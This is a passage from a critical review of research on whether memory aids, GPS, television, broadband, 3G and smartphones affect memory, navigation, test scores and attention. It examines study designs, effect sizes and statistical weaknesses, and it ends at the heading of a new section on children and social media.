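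People's scores were also closer together when they had an aid. This could mean that aids help those with poor memories most, but Richmond (2024) describes the evidence for that as mixed. Scores would also be closer together if the aid made the task so easy that almost everyone got nearly everything right.

The work that Burnett and Richmond draw on mostly concerns reminders, shopping lists and notes, and little of it concerns search engines. Their main result is also about how well people perform while using an aid. It is a good reason to write down a doctor's appointment, but it can't show whether people who write down their appointments for twenty years become worse at remembering them unaided.

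### From minutes to years

In almost all of these experiments, as in the calculator trials, both groups had already used the technology for years, so comparing them could not reveal any loss that both had already suffered. The experiments do show how people treat a fact when they expect to find it again.

Repetition could still turn a small effect into a large one. A person who looks up several facts a day and keeps few of them will know less after ten years than someone who learned them, even if both can memorize a list equally well. Knowing less might also make them worse at searching, since prior knowledge helps people notice wrong answers and learn from right ones. But people who search also come across facts they would never have met otherwise, and an hour-long experiment cannot show which effect is larger over a decade.

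One longer study, a randomized trial cited by Gong and Yang, did start with people who had no experience of the internet. Slegers, van Boxtel and Jolles (2009) taught healthy older adults to use computers and the internet and found no evidence that this changed their cognitive abilities. The result is reassuring about adults who learned to remember things long before they could search, but it provides little evidence about children who have always had a search engine. Better evidence about those children comes from places that got internet access at different times.

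## Tracking GPS users

The experiments on search engines mostly lasted less than an hour, but researchers who study satellite navigation have tried to measure the effect of years of use. They ask people how much they have relied on GPS, then test how well they find their way without it. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) did this with 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. In interviews, the drivers described how their GPS use had changed over the years, and the researchers estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers also filled in two questionnaires, one on how often they relied on GPS and one on how dependent on it they felt.

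### Two virtual mazes

People can find a place by remembering where landmarks lie in relation to each other, which lets them work out a route they have never taken. This spatial memory depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also helps people remember events. People can also learn a series of actions, such as turning left at the church, which takes less thought but works only on the route where they learned it. Following GPS instructions is much like this second method, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy GPS users to rely on it even without the device.

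They tested this with two computer mazes. In one, participants stood at the center of twelve paths, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. The paths appeared in pairs, and participants learned which path in each pair led to an object. Then the researchers paired the paths differently and left the objects where they were. Someone who remembered that an object lay a bit to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. In the other maze, participants collected objects from four of eight paths, then had to find the remaining objects without revisiting those four paths. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and said which landmarks they had noticed and used.

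Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse the first time they saw the new pairs, drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks. The correlations were weak, between −0.20 and −0.26 on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect negative one. GPS hours therefore accounted for at most 7 percent of the differences between drivers on any of these measures. Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else. Nine of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and performance were significant, by a fairly lenient test that looked for an effect in only one direction.

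### Thirteen people, three years later

The researchers had not planned a second session. When they decided to hold one about three years later, many participants, mostly students, had moved away or were hard to reach, and only 13 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests. The correlation was −0.68 for the second attempt at the new pairs and −0.52 for map drawing, after adjusting for how each person had started out.

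These correlations are much larger than those in the first session, but a sample of 13 often produces large correlations by chance. If GPS use had no effect, 95 percent of samples this size would show a correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6 with two background factors held constant, as they are here. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations for the follow-up and found seven significant, three of which fall inside that range. They argue that their statistical method, which draws many new samples from the original data, protects against false positives from running many tests, but it doesn't when applied to each correlation separately.

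The two sessions also differ in which skill appears to suffer. In the first session, lifetime GPS hours correlated with performance on the first attempt at the new pairs (−0.22) but hardly with performance on the second (−0.08). In the follow-up, GPS use was unrelated to changes on the first attempt (0.05) but strongly related to changes on the second. The results for map drawing and the use of landmarks are more convincing because they were in the same direction both times. The follow-up is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is weak evidence on its own. Krakauer's claim about expert navigators relies partly on a three-year result of this kind.

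The paper's title makes a causal claim, that GPS use harms spatial memory. The argument for it is that if poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, people with a bad sense of direction would have used it more. But drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction were unrelated to their lifetime GPS hours (0.07), and in the follow-up, people who used GPS more did not report that their sense of direction had got worse.

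This argument depends on people being able to judge their own sense of direction, and these drivers apparently couldn't. Their self-ratings had no significant relation to any measure in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then did worse on the new pairs. Poor navigators could therefore have used GPS more without the self-ratings showing it. A better check would be whether people with low maze scores in the first session used GPS more over the next three years. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from so small a group, but that warning is missing from the paper's title.

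### What 23 studies found

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 studies and pools the results of 18. It separates three outcomes that other writers often treat as one.

| Outcome | How researchers measured it | Correlation with GPS use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place | Pointing toward landmarks, drawing maps | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
| Wayfinding | Reaching a destination, usually with GPS still on | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) |
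| Sense of direction | People's ratings of themselves | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) |

Eight of the nine experiments on wayfinding tested people while they were using GPS, and six of those eight found that it helped. Because these eight measured assisted performance, they don't show that GPS leaves people's own ability to find their way intact. Miola and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how people find their way after the device is gone. The strongest of the three correlations concerns what people believe about themselves, which in Montreal had little to do with how they performed.

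Only the figure for knowledge of a place comes close to measuring unaided ability, and it combines correlational studies and experiments, which disagree. In all five correlational studies, people who used GPS more knew less about the places they had explored. In the six experiments, two groups with GPS learned less than the comparison group, two learned more on at least one measure, and two learned about the same. In one of the experiments where the GPS group learned more, people could still consult the GPS during the test. If poor navigators choose GPS, that would explain the disagreement, since in an experiment the researcher decides who gets the device. However, most of the experiments lasted a single session, which is too short for a skill to fade.

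Miola and colleagues judged five of the 23 studies to have a high risk of bias and 11 a moderate risk. The experiments tended to use different navigation tasks, and researchers rarely showed that a task gave consistent results.

### Which came first?

*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) gives two explanations for the correlations. People who let a device guide them may get too little practice at navigating and lose the skill. Alternatively, people who get lost easily, or worry that they will, may use GPS because they need it. Each effect could also reinforce the other, as in Krakauer's loop.

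The researchers surveyed 249 people, nearly all students, about four uses of GPS: following turn-by-turn directions, looking over a route before leaving, checking time and traffic, and finding something like a gas station on the way. If lack of practice causes the harm, turn-by-turn directions should do the most damage, because they replace the driver's own decisions. Checking traffic should do less, because drivers can't know current traffic from memory.

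Sixty-one of the participants also explored a virtual campus, then pointed toward its buildings and placed them on a blank map. People who said they depended more on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34). The correlation with using turn-by-turn directions was weaker (−0.23) and not significant, and the correlations with using route planning and traffic estimates were almost zero. The practice explanation predicts this order. But people who know they get lost would also choose turn-by-turn directions over traffic estimates, and Topete and colleagues conclude that their data can't settle the matter. The survey does show that people still do some of their own navigation. They used GPS most often to check time and traffic, and used every function less in places they knew.

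A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no link between GPS reliance and navigation performance. It tested 817 Americans with *Sea Hero Quest*, a phone game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real cities. Players study a map, put it away and steer a boat to a series of checkpoints. The study measured GPS reliance with the questionnaire from Montreal, minus one item. People who relied more on GPS traveled no farther to reach the checkpoints than people who relied on it less. The paper also reports that the relationship between GPS reliance and performance differed slightly between men and women, but it describes this result as significant in one place and not in another.

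If the game and the Montreal mazes measure the same skill, a sample this large should have revealed a correlation of about −0.2. But they may measure different skills, because the boat game has few landmarks and requires people to memorize a map at once, while the mazes require them to learn from landmarks over repeated visits. Even so, the result makes a general loss of navigation ability less likely. The result is also hard to attribute to people having learned to navigate before GPS, because the participants were 26 on average and many had probably carried a phone with maps since their teens.

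That explanation is more plausible for the 895 drivers, average age 71, in Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*. More than four in five used GPS. Those who used it more often rated their own sense of direction lower, but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. When drivers were grouped by how they used GPS, the one exception was those who kept it as a backup in case they forgot the route. They scored 84 on a test of remembering where information came from, compared with 91 for nonusers. People whose memory has started to fail have good reason to want a backup, so this difference probably doesn't mean that the backup harmed their memory.

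The older drivers' low confidence could have led them to use GPS, or years of using GPS could have lowered their confidence. If GPS lowered it, its effect on metacognition was the opposite of that of search engines, which led people to overestimate what they knew. A driver following spoken directions through an unfamiliar town knows that the directions come from the device.

GPS may also help people keep driving. Among the drivers with below-average wayfinding scores, those who used GPS drove about 6,400 miles a year and those who didn't drove about 5,000. People who drive a lot have more reason to buy a device, so part of this gap would exist even if GPS had no effect. But how well people navigate with GPS is what matters for a 75-year-old who might otherwise stop visiting friends in the next town.

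Generations could still differ, since people who have always had GPS may never develop the skill. In *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages and considered their results consistent with that worry. The evidence is weak because it comes from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, and the participants rated their own sense of direction. A survey carried out at one time also can't separate the effect of belonging to a younger generation from the effect of being young, since a 20-year-old has had thirty fewer years than a 50-year-old to practice finding their way.

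### Learning one route

Experiments can settle the smaller question of whether people learn less about a route when GPS guides them along it. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes. According to Dahmani and Bohbot, one group used GPS, one used maps, and one walked unaided after an experimenter had led them along the route once. At the end of each route, participants pointed back toward the start and drew the way they had come. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group the experimenter had led.

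The comparison is not quite fair, because the unaided walkers saw each route twice. But the GPS group also stopped more often and walked farther than either of the other groups, so the device did not help them during the walk either. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers' explanations were that people were unfamiliar with the device, that its screen was too small to show both their position and their destination, and that they stared at it instead of looking around. Now that people use phones, most no longer have the first two problems.

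The review by Miola and colleagues includes a 2012 study by Stefan Münzer and colleagues. Participants with GPS-style directions made fewer wrong turns than those with a map or compass, but learned less about the area's layout.

How much people learn also depends on what the device tells them. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, had 46 people in a driving simulator follow spoken directions through a virtual city on a route with seven turns. One group heard ordinary instructions to turn at the next intersection. A second group heard instructions that named a landmark and said what it was for, such as a concert hall where one can attend concerts. A third group heard the landmark with a personal detail, such as a movie theater that was showing a favorite film.

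Everyone then unexpectedly had to drive the route again without directions. Drivers who had heard ordinary instructions made an average of 4.9 errors, compared with 2.3 for those who had heard about landmarks and 1.5 for those who had also heard personal details. The difference between the two landmark groups could be due to chance. On the first drive, both landmark groups had driven as well as the group with ordinary instructions and had not found the task significantly more demanding.

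Gramann and colleagues did not include a group that learned the route without GPS, so they can't say whether the new instructions restored all the learning that GPS had prevented. They also tested everyone within an hour. But if naming a concert hall can halve the errors, GPS need not be as opaque as it is in Krakauer's model, and designers could help users learn more from it.

A driver who learned little about one route hasn't lost the ability to learn routes, just as students who don't memorize a saved fact can still memorize. She may have paid attention to something else. The experiments make it plausible that years of GPS guidance would leave people knowing their own city less well, but they don't show that those people would be slower to learn a new city without GPS.

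### London taxi drivers

The best evidence that practice can change adults' navigation ability comes from people who navigated far more than usual. London taxi drivers must memorize thousands of streets and landmarks to qualify, which takes several years. In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported that qualified drivers had more tissue at the back of the hippocampus than other people, and that the difference was larger in those who had driven a taxi longer.

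People whose brains already suited the job might have been more likely to become taxi drivers. To test this, Katherine Woollett and Maguire scanned trainees at the start and again several years later, in a study published in 2011. The back of the hippocampus had grown in those who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who had never trained, although the groups had looked alike at the start. The trainees who qualified weren't randomly selected, and they had probably studied harder, but a difference that appears only after training is much better evidence of cause than anything in the GPS studies. The training also seemed to have a drawback, since the newly qualified drivers did worse than the others at remembering a complex drawing.

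The taxi studies show that the adult brain responds to heavy demands on spatial memory, but they don't show that GPS shrinks the hippocampus. The trainees went from ordinary navigation to years of intensive study, whereas a commuter who buys a GPS device goes from a little navigation to somewhat less. How the brain responds to such a modest reduction would have to be tested separately.

### The missing trial

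In *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) gave 17 people glasses that displayed GPS directions and asked them to navigate with the glasses for at least three hours a week over three months. Another 16 people got around on foot without GPS. At the end, the groups didn't differ in how well they found their way around a virtual city without a map.

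The result is reassuring only about light use. Sensors in the glasses showed that people wore them while walking or cycling with GPS for an average of 15 hours over the three months, or about 10 minutes a day. The researchers assigned people to groups partly by their willingness to wear the device, and put volunteers who already wore glasses in the comparison group. With 33 people, they could have missed even a fairly large effect.

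Brain scans suggested that the hippocampus had become less closely linked to other regions in the GPS group and more closely linked in the comparison group. Fajnerová and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. For the right hippocampus, six of the 63 links they tested had changed, whereas about three would have appeared to change by chance.

Miola and colleagues searched for studies up to the end of 2022 and found none that randomly assigned people to use GPS or go without it for months or years. Such a trial would not be especially difficult. Researchers could recruit new drivers and pay a random half of them to plan trips on a map and drive without spoken directions for a year, while the other half used turn-by-turn directions as most drivers do. Phone records would show who complied. Everyone would learn the layout of an unfamiliar town without any device at the start, at the end,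 and six months after the payments stopped, to see whether any difference lasted.

The researchers would need about 400 drivers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They should also recruit experienced drivers who have used GPS for years and ask half of them to give it up. If only the new drivers benefited from going without GPS, it would seem to interfere more with learning to navigate than with keeping the skill. If neither new nor experienced drivers benefited, most of the correlation between GPS use and poor navigation would probably arise because people who know they get lost easily use GPS more.

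## Test scores where television and the internet arrived first

Television and the internet took years to reach every town because companies had to build transmitters, lay cables or put up masts. Economists have used these delays as natural experiments covering hundreds of thousands of people and up to several decades.

### Cable television in Norway

Until 1981, most Norwegians could watch only one channel, run by a state broadcaster with a duty to educate. The government then let local cable networks carry satellite channels. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2016), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, used records of more than 11,000 networks to work out how many years of cable coverage boys born between 1974 and 1987 had before they turned 18. They then looked at the boys' scores on the army's test of arithmetic, word similarities and figures.

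To estimate cable's effect on test scores, economists compare the change in scores between older and younger men in towns that got cable with the change in towns that didn't. Suppose the average score fell by three points in a town that got cable and by two points in a town that didn't. The town without cable shows roughly what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of cable is a loss of one point. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the towns and any trend they share. Both matter here, because cable companies built in densely populated places, which differ from the countryside in many ways, and scores were falling across the country. The method fails if something else changed in the cable towns at the same time, such as the quality of city schools.

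Hernæs and colleagues give good reasons to think that cable companies did not choose places where scores were about to fall. Demand for cable exceeded supply everywhere. Of the 1980 municipal characteristics they examined, including education, income and men's test scores, only population density clearly predicted later coverage. They therefore allowed for separate trends in densely and sparsely populated places, and compared municipalities within the same county.

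A year of full coverage lowered scores by 0.0053 standard deviations, or about 0.08 IQ points. Over a whole childhood this adds up to

0.08 × 18 = 1.4 IQ points

By Brinch and Galloway's estimate, five months of extra schooling would raise a boy's score by about as much as cable lowered it. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.16 points a year to practically no effect. For each year of coverage, boys were also a third of a percentage point less likely to finish high school on time, while girls were no less likely to. Women did not take the army's test, so nobody knows whether cable would have affected their scores.

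The published estimate, as reported in The Upshot's *You Are What You Watch*, is that ten years of cable lowered scores by 1.8 points, more than twice the earlier figure per year. According to the article, the researchers compared siblings, who share parents and a home but had cable for different numbers of years. In the 2016 version, a comparison of brothers gave the same loss as the main analysis, but its margin of error was almost five times as wide, so it added little support. Cable probably did lower boys' scores a little, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate more than doubled between versions.

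The researchers' explanation is that television displaced reading. In Norwegian surveys of 9- to 18-year-olds, boys with cable watched 11 or 12 minutes more television a day than other boys and read about five minutes less. Over ten years, five minutes a day comes to more than 300 hours of reading. Girls with cable watched 19 minutes more but read as much as other girls, which could be why their graduation rate did not suffer. However, families chose whether to subscribe, so the surveys are less convincing than the main comparison, which relies on accidental timing.

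Results for subgroups are too inconsistent to support the theory that cable harmed boys by replacing reading. If the theory were right, boys from bookish homes should have lost most. The published version of *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (2017) reports the largest losses among boys from more educated families, but Hernæs (2015), in *Essays in applied microeconomics*, had reported stronger effects on the sons of low-income parents.

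### Early television in the United States

American children in the 1950s watched about three hours of television a day, far more than cable added in Norway, and it seems to have done them no serious harm. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, made use of a freeze on new stations. The federal regulator stopped licensing them from September 1948 to April 1952 because existing stations were interfering with each other, so some cities got television years later than others.

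The test scores come from a 1965 survey of more than 300,000 students in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city where television began in 1954, the sixth graders had grown up with it from birth, the ninth graders from about age three and the twelfth graders from about age six. If early viewing did harm, that city's twelfth graders should have done unusually well compared with its sixth graders. A city that had television from 1948 should have shown no such pattern.

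Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each extra year with a television at home between the ages of two and six raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. The true effect could be zero, but they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 a year. The gains were larger in reading (0.06) and general knowledge (0.07), though both were of borderline statistical significance. Scores in reading, vocabulary and general knowledge rose most among children who did not speak English at home, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and nonwhite children. Television also helped more where parents had spent less time reading to their children, and all of these differences fit the displacement account.

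The Norwegian and American results are compatible. A loss of 0.005 standard deviations a year is far too small for the American study to detect. Nearly every child in that study also had television available by age six, so it compares an early start with a slightly later one. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that it provides no information about viewing at school age.

They also showed that ordinary correlations between viewing and test scores can be unreliable. Using the same students, they could produce a strong positive or strong negative correlation, depending on which background characteristics they adjusted for.

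The programs matter as well. The Norwegian cable channels devoted 75 percent of their time to entertainment and 10 percent to advertisements, while the state broadcaster devoted almost 40 percent to news, documentaries, science and similar programs. The Upshot describes a 1970 experiment with educational television. Researchers randomly chose some low-income parents of three- to five-year-olds and encouraged them to let their children watch *Sesame Street*, which was designed to teach early reading and counting. About 93 percent of these children watched it, compared with 35 percent of the others, and after six months they had gained 5.4 IQ points relative to the others. Some of that gain may have faded, but Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found that children in counties with better reception of the program were less likely to fall behind a grade at school, which suggests that some of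 the benefit lasted.

### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

In the early 1980s, the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a network of commercial channels, later called Mediaset. Entertainment and films filled about 90 percent of its airtime between 1983 and 1987, while the state channels gave more than half of theirs to news and education. Mediaset had no news programs until 1991, and Berlusconi entered politics only at the end of 1993.

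Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, obtained the position and power of all 1,710 transmitters that the Italian network Mediaset used in 1985. They calculated how strong the signal was in each municipality, and how strong it would have been if Italy were flat. Within small areas, they compared towns that would have had equally good reception on flat ground but didn't because, for example, a ridge blocked the signal to one of them. They also adjusted for altitude and the roughness of the terrain. Almost everyone could watch Mediaset by 1990, but the towns that got it early had it for about three years longer on average.

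In 1994, the vote share of Berlusconi's new party, Forza Italia, was 0.85 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of signal strength nine years earlier. The advantage stayed about the same in the next four elections, up to 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when a new populist party, the Five Star Movement, did half a point better in the same places. Signal strength had no clear relation to how towns voted between 1976 and 1992, so it is unlikely that the towns already differed politically.

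This is the best evidence so far of a lasting change in opinion, because the towns still voted differently after 18 years of equal access to Mediaset. But the change came from two groups, probably for different reasons.

People aged 55 or over in 1985 seem to have become loyal to Mediaset. Those with a strong early signal were 17 percentage points more likely to get their news from the network after 1991, and that news favored Berlusconi. They may have weighed evidence as before but seen different evidence, as people did in the experiments on biased search rankings.

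Durante and colleagues suggest that entertainment television made people who were under ten in 1985 less skilled and less interested in public life, and so more receptive to simple political messages. In an international survey that tested Italian adults in 2012, this group scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy, and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy, for each standard deviation increase in signal strength. They were also less interested in politics. People who first got entertainment television when they were older showed no clear loss of skills.

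A quarter of a standard deviation is a large effect for a few extra years of light entertainment, and it is probably an overestimate. The confidence interval for numeracy runs from 2 to 32 points on a test with an average of 253, and the interval for literacy includes zero. The Italian army's tests of 1.36 million young men suggest a much smaller effect. A stronger signal lowered their scores by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The average score was 5.1 and 2.4 percent of the men scored 1 or 2, so the standard deviation was at least 0.48. The loss was therefore at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

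The army tested men who were 7 to 12 in 1985, slightly older than the children in the adult survey, which could explain part of the gap. But it tested nearly 300 times as many people as the whole Italian survey, so its figure deserves more weight. A small loss of skill would also be less likely to explain how these children voted as adults. Durante and colleagues show that both changes followed early access to Mediaset, but not that the loss of skill caused the change in votes.

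### Mobile internet and home broadband

The largest study of this kind covers 3G, the mobile networks that first made the internet reasonably fast on phones. In *3G Internet and Human Capital Development*, Jain and Stemper (2025) combined coverage maps with 2.5 million scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. The scores cover 82 countries between 2000 and 2018. PISA records whether a school is in a village, town, city or large city, but not its exact location, so Jain and Stemper compared, for example, Italian villages with Italian cities as coverage spread. They controlled for any change that affected all of Italy or villages in every country.

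Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowered scores by 0.07 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.05 in reading and 0.04 in science. Students typically gain 0.2 to 0.3 in a year, so Jain and Stemper put the loss at about a quarter of a year's learning. Before 3G arrived, scores in the places that got it early had not been diverging from scores elsewhere. The researchers also randomly shuffled the coverage histories among places to see how often chance would produce such losses, and only 2 of 600 shuffled results were worse than the real ones. The method's weak point is that if village schools in some countries improved or declined just as 3G reached cities, it could mistake that change for an effect of phones.

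Students with 3G spent about five more hours a week online. They also spent about 20 more minutes a week on homework, but were less likely to use the internet for schoolwork and much more likely to use social media every day. Jain and Stemper suspect that distraction made the students' study time less productive.

Only exposure to 3G mobile internet between the ages of 13 and 15 clearly lowered scores, by about 0.025 standard deviations per year of exposure. If mobile internet permanently damaged children's development, those who got it at eight should also have done worse at 15. The result is more consistent with teenagers learning less while they have a phone, though few eight-year-olds in those years would have had their own phone. Students still had 3G when they took the test, so the scores can't show whether they would have caught up without it.

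Studies of home broadband give more favorable results. Sanchis-Guarner, Montalban and Weinhardt (2024), in *Home broadband and human capital formation*, compared English pupils who lived close together but on opposite sides of an invisible boundary between telephone exchanges, so their connection speeds could differ greatly for reasons unrelated to their families. Boeri (2026), in *High-speed Broadband and Educational Achievements*, followed three million students while a national program raised coverage of fast household broadband from 40 to 80 percent. Ackermann, Awaworyi Churchill and Smyth, in *Broadband Internet and Cognitive Functioning*, used the gradual construction of Australia's national network to study crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

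| Study | What changed | Who took the tests | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Stemper | 3G arrived | 15-year-olds in 82 countries | Loss of 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations |
| Sanchis-Guarner and colleagues | Home broadband 1 Mbit/s faster | English pupils | Gain of 0.05 standard deviations |
| Boeri | Fast home broadband became available | Eighth graders | None in literacy or mathematics |
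| Ackermann and colleagues | High-speed network arrived | Australians in a household survey | Loss in crystallized intelligence, none in fluid except among young adults |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Students can use a phone anywhere, often out of their parents' sight, while a home connection may serve a computer in the living room. The English study also measured the effect of faster broadband on pupils who may already have been online for years, while the 3G study measured the effect of mobile internet arriving. In England the gains came from more educational use, whereas students with 3G used the internet less for schoolwork. Jain and Stemper found roughly no effect in high-income countries, so the two studies do not clearly conflict about England. Students in those countries may have been online at home before 3G arrived, or their parents may have supervised them more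 closely.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Pupils who use the internet for homework can improve at school subjects while adults who read fewer books fall behind in vocabulary. Hernæs and colleagues cite Swedish research in which extra days of school raised young men's crystallized scores but not their fluid ones. Acquired knowledge therefore seems to depend more than fluid ability on how people spend their time, which fits the Australian result.

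Family background is the most consistent influence on how scores changed. Faster broadband helped English pupils who were not poor enough to get free school meals. Boeri found gains among students from advantaged homes and losses among many of the others, so the gap widened even though the average effect was zero. The losses from 3G also appeared smaller for students with a university-educated parent, though this result is uncertain. American television in the 1950s instead helped disadvantaged children most, perhaps because a television station sent the same programs to every home, while internet users can choose between a mathematics lesson and a game.

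The effects do not vary consistently with prior ability. In England, the strongest pupils gained the most, while Boeri found that students who had done badly in fifth grade benefited. In mathematics and reading, 3G did the most harm to the lowest-scoring students.

### The rise and fall of IQ scores

If information technologies had large effects on general ability, those effects might show up in the test scores of whole populations. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In Norway and several other countries, the rise later stopped or reversed.

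In TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg describe their study of army test scores for nearly all Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. Some researchers had blamed genes for the decline, on the theory that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Such a change would lower the average across families, but it would not make younger brothers score worse than older ones, because brothers draw their genes from the same parents.

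Both the rise and the fall in scores appeared among brothers. In a simple comparison, the decline was smaller within families than between them. The two declines matched once Bratsberg and Rogeberg adjusted for changes in how birth order affected scores, for the tendency of an exceptional scorer's brothers to score closer to the average, and for missing scores among less able men. The causes must therefore lie in the environment, but the data can't show which of the many environmental changes was responsible.

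Cable television probably explains only part of the decline. Between the men born in 1974 and those born in 1987, average exposure rose by about three years and the average score fell by 1.9 points. Hernæs and colleagues estimated in 2016 that each year of exposure lowered scores by 0.08 points, which would account for 0.24 points, or about 12 percent of the fall. The larger published estimate would raise this share to about 28 percent.

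The decline also began too early for the web or smartphones, two popular explanations, to have started it. Scores began to fall with men who took the test around 1993, when hardly anyone used the web, and the youngest men in the data took it around 2009, before most teenagers had smartphones. These technologies may still have affected later generations. Television itself had reached Norway in the 1960s, so the boys whose scores were still rising had grown up with it too. Either the state channel did little harm, or better schooling, health and nutrition outweighed whatever harm it did.

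### Older adults who use computers and phones

Some critics predict that a lifetime of digital technology will leave people with poorer memory and reasoning in old age, an idea called the digital dementia hypothesis. The rival technological reserve hypothesis is that using the technology helps preserve these abilities. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin compared the two in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (2025), which pools 57 studies of 411,430 older adults. People who used digital technology had 58 percent lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in every 100 nonusers were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be.

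This difference is much larger than any in the natural experiments, and there is some reason to think it is partly causal. It remained after adjustments for education, income and health. In studies that followed people over time, users also became impaired at a lower rate. A benefit is plausible because learning to use an unfamiliar device is demanding, and messages and video calls keep people in touch with friends and family.

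But all the studies were observational, and the association could easily run the other way. Dementia develops over many years, and a person whose memory has begun to fail may give up online banking long before seeing a doctor. Studies that follow people for only a few years can't remove this problem. Measured education and income also capture only part of the difference between 70-year-olds who buy tablets and those who don't. The randomized trial by Slegers and colleagues, which avoided these problems, found no benefit.

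Devices might also delay a dementia diagnosis without protecting the brain. Doctors diagnose dementia partly by whether people can manage their daily lives, and someone whose phone reminds her to take her pills and pay her bills may manage for longer. This is a real benefit, but it is an improvement in assisted performance.

The association counts against the idea that computers have damaged the minds of most people who are now old. They adopted digital technology as adults, after learning to read, calculate and find their way without it. The first people to have smartphones as teenagers will not reach their late sixties until the 2060s.

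## Randomized trials of social media and smartphones

Almost all adults who might take part in a trial already own a smartphone, so trials usually test the effects of giving up an app, or the phone's internet connection, for a few weeks. The largest of these trials measured political opinions, and those that measured attention had far fewer participants.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone owners in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a laptop. A random half started at once, and the rest started two weeks later. Everyone took a five-minute attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four. They watched a series of pictures and pressed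 a key for each city but not for mountains, which made up one in ten of the pictures.

In the group that blocked the internet at once, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Accuracy on the test rose from 2.75 to 2.91, on a scale that counts both missed cities and wrong key presses. The waiting group's accuracy hardly changed (2.85, then 2.81), so practice with the test can't explain the gain. When the waiting group later blocked the internet, its accuracy rose to 3.00.

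The paper gives the average gain as 0.23, but this is not the *d* used elsewhere, because it divides the gain by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their scores. The spread of scores was about 0.8, so for the first group

*d* = (2.91 − 2.75) / 0.8 = 0.2

The researchers estimate that this gain is about as much attention as people lose in ten years of aging. The comparison sounds large mainly because attention declines slowly with age. In the first two weeks, 59 percent of the blocking group improved, compared with 46 percent of the waiting group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in sixteen.

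Most participants did not keep to the block as agreed. Of the 467, 266 set it up and only 119 kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Castelo and colleagues sensibly kept those who did not comply in their main analysis, since dropping them would have left only the most disciplined people in the blocking groups. But only 244 people completed all three attention tests properly, and those who stayed in the study had started with better attention than those who left.

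The people who kept the block on gained only slightly more than average (0.26 compared with 0.23), though they should have gained much more if the block caused the gain. The researchers suggest that using the phone less may be enough to produce the gain. Or people may have tried harder on the attention test because they expected to do better. They knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83 percent had said at the start that they were motivated to cut down. A high score is harder to fake on an attention test than on a mood questionnaire, but most people can concentrate harder for five minutes if they want to.

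During the block, people spent more time outdoors, exercising and seeing friends, and slept a little more. These changes explained part of the improvement in mood and mental health, as the displacement account predicts, but none of the improvement in attention. Attention may have improved because people were interrupted less, though the trial did not test this.

Two weeks after the first group got its mobile internet back, phone use had risen to 265 minutes a day and accuracy had fallen to 2.85, so people had kept 0.10 of their 0.16-point gain. The drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The paper reports that mood and mental health were still significantly better than at the start, but does not report this for attention.

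These results count against the idea that smartphones have permanently damaged adults' attention. The participants were 32 on average, and most had probably owned smartphones for years. Two weeks without mobile internet could not have restored an ability that those years had destroyed, so the part that recovered must have been a temporary effect of being connected, or of how people approached the test. There could still be a further loss that two weeks can't undo, but it would be hard to measure because adults who have never owned a smartphone, the natural comparison group, are now rare and unusual in other ways. The trial also provides no evidence about people who got a phone as children.

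### Children who used more social media each year

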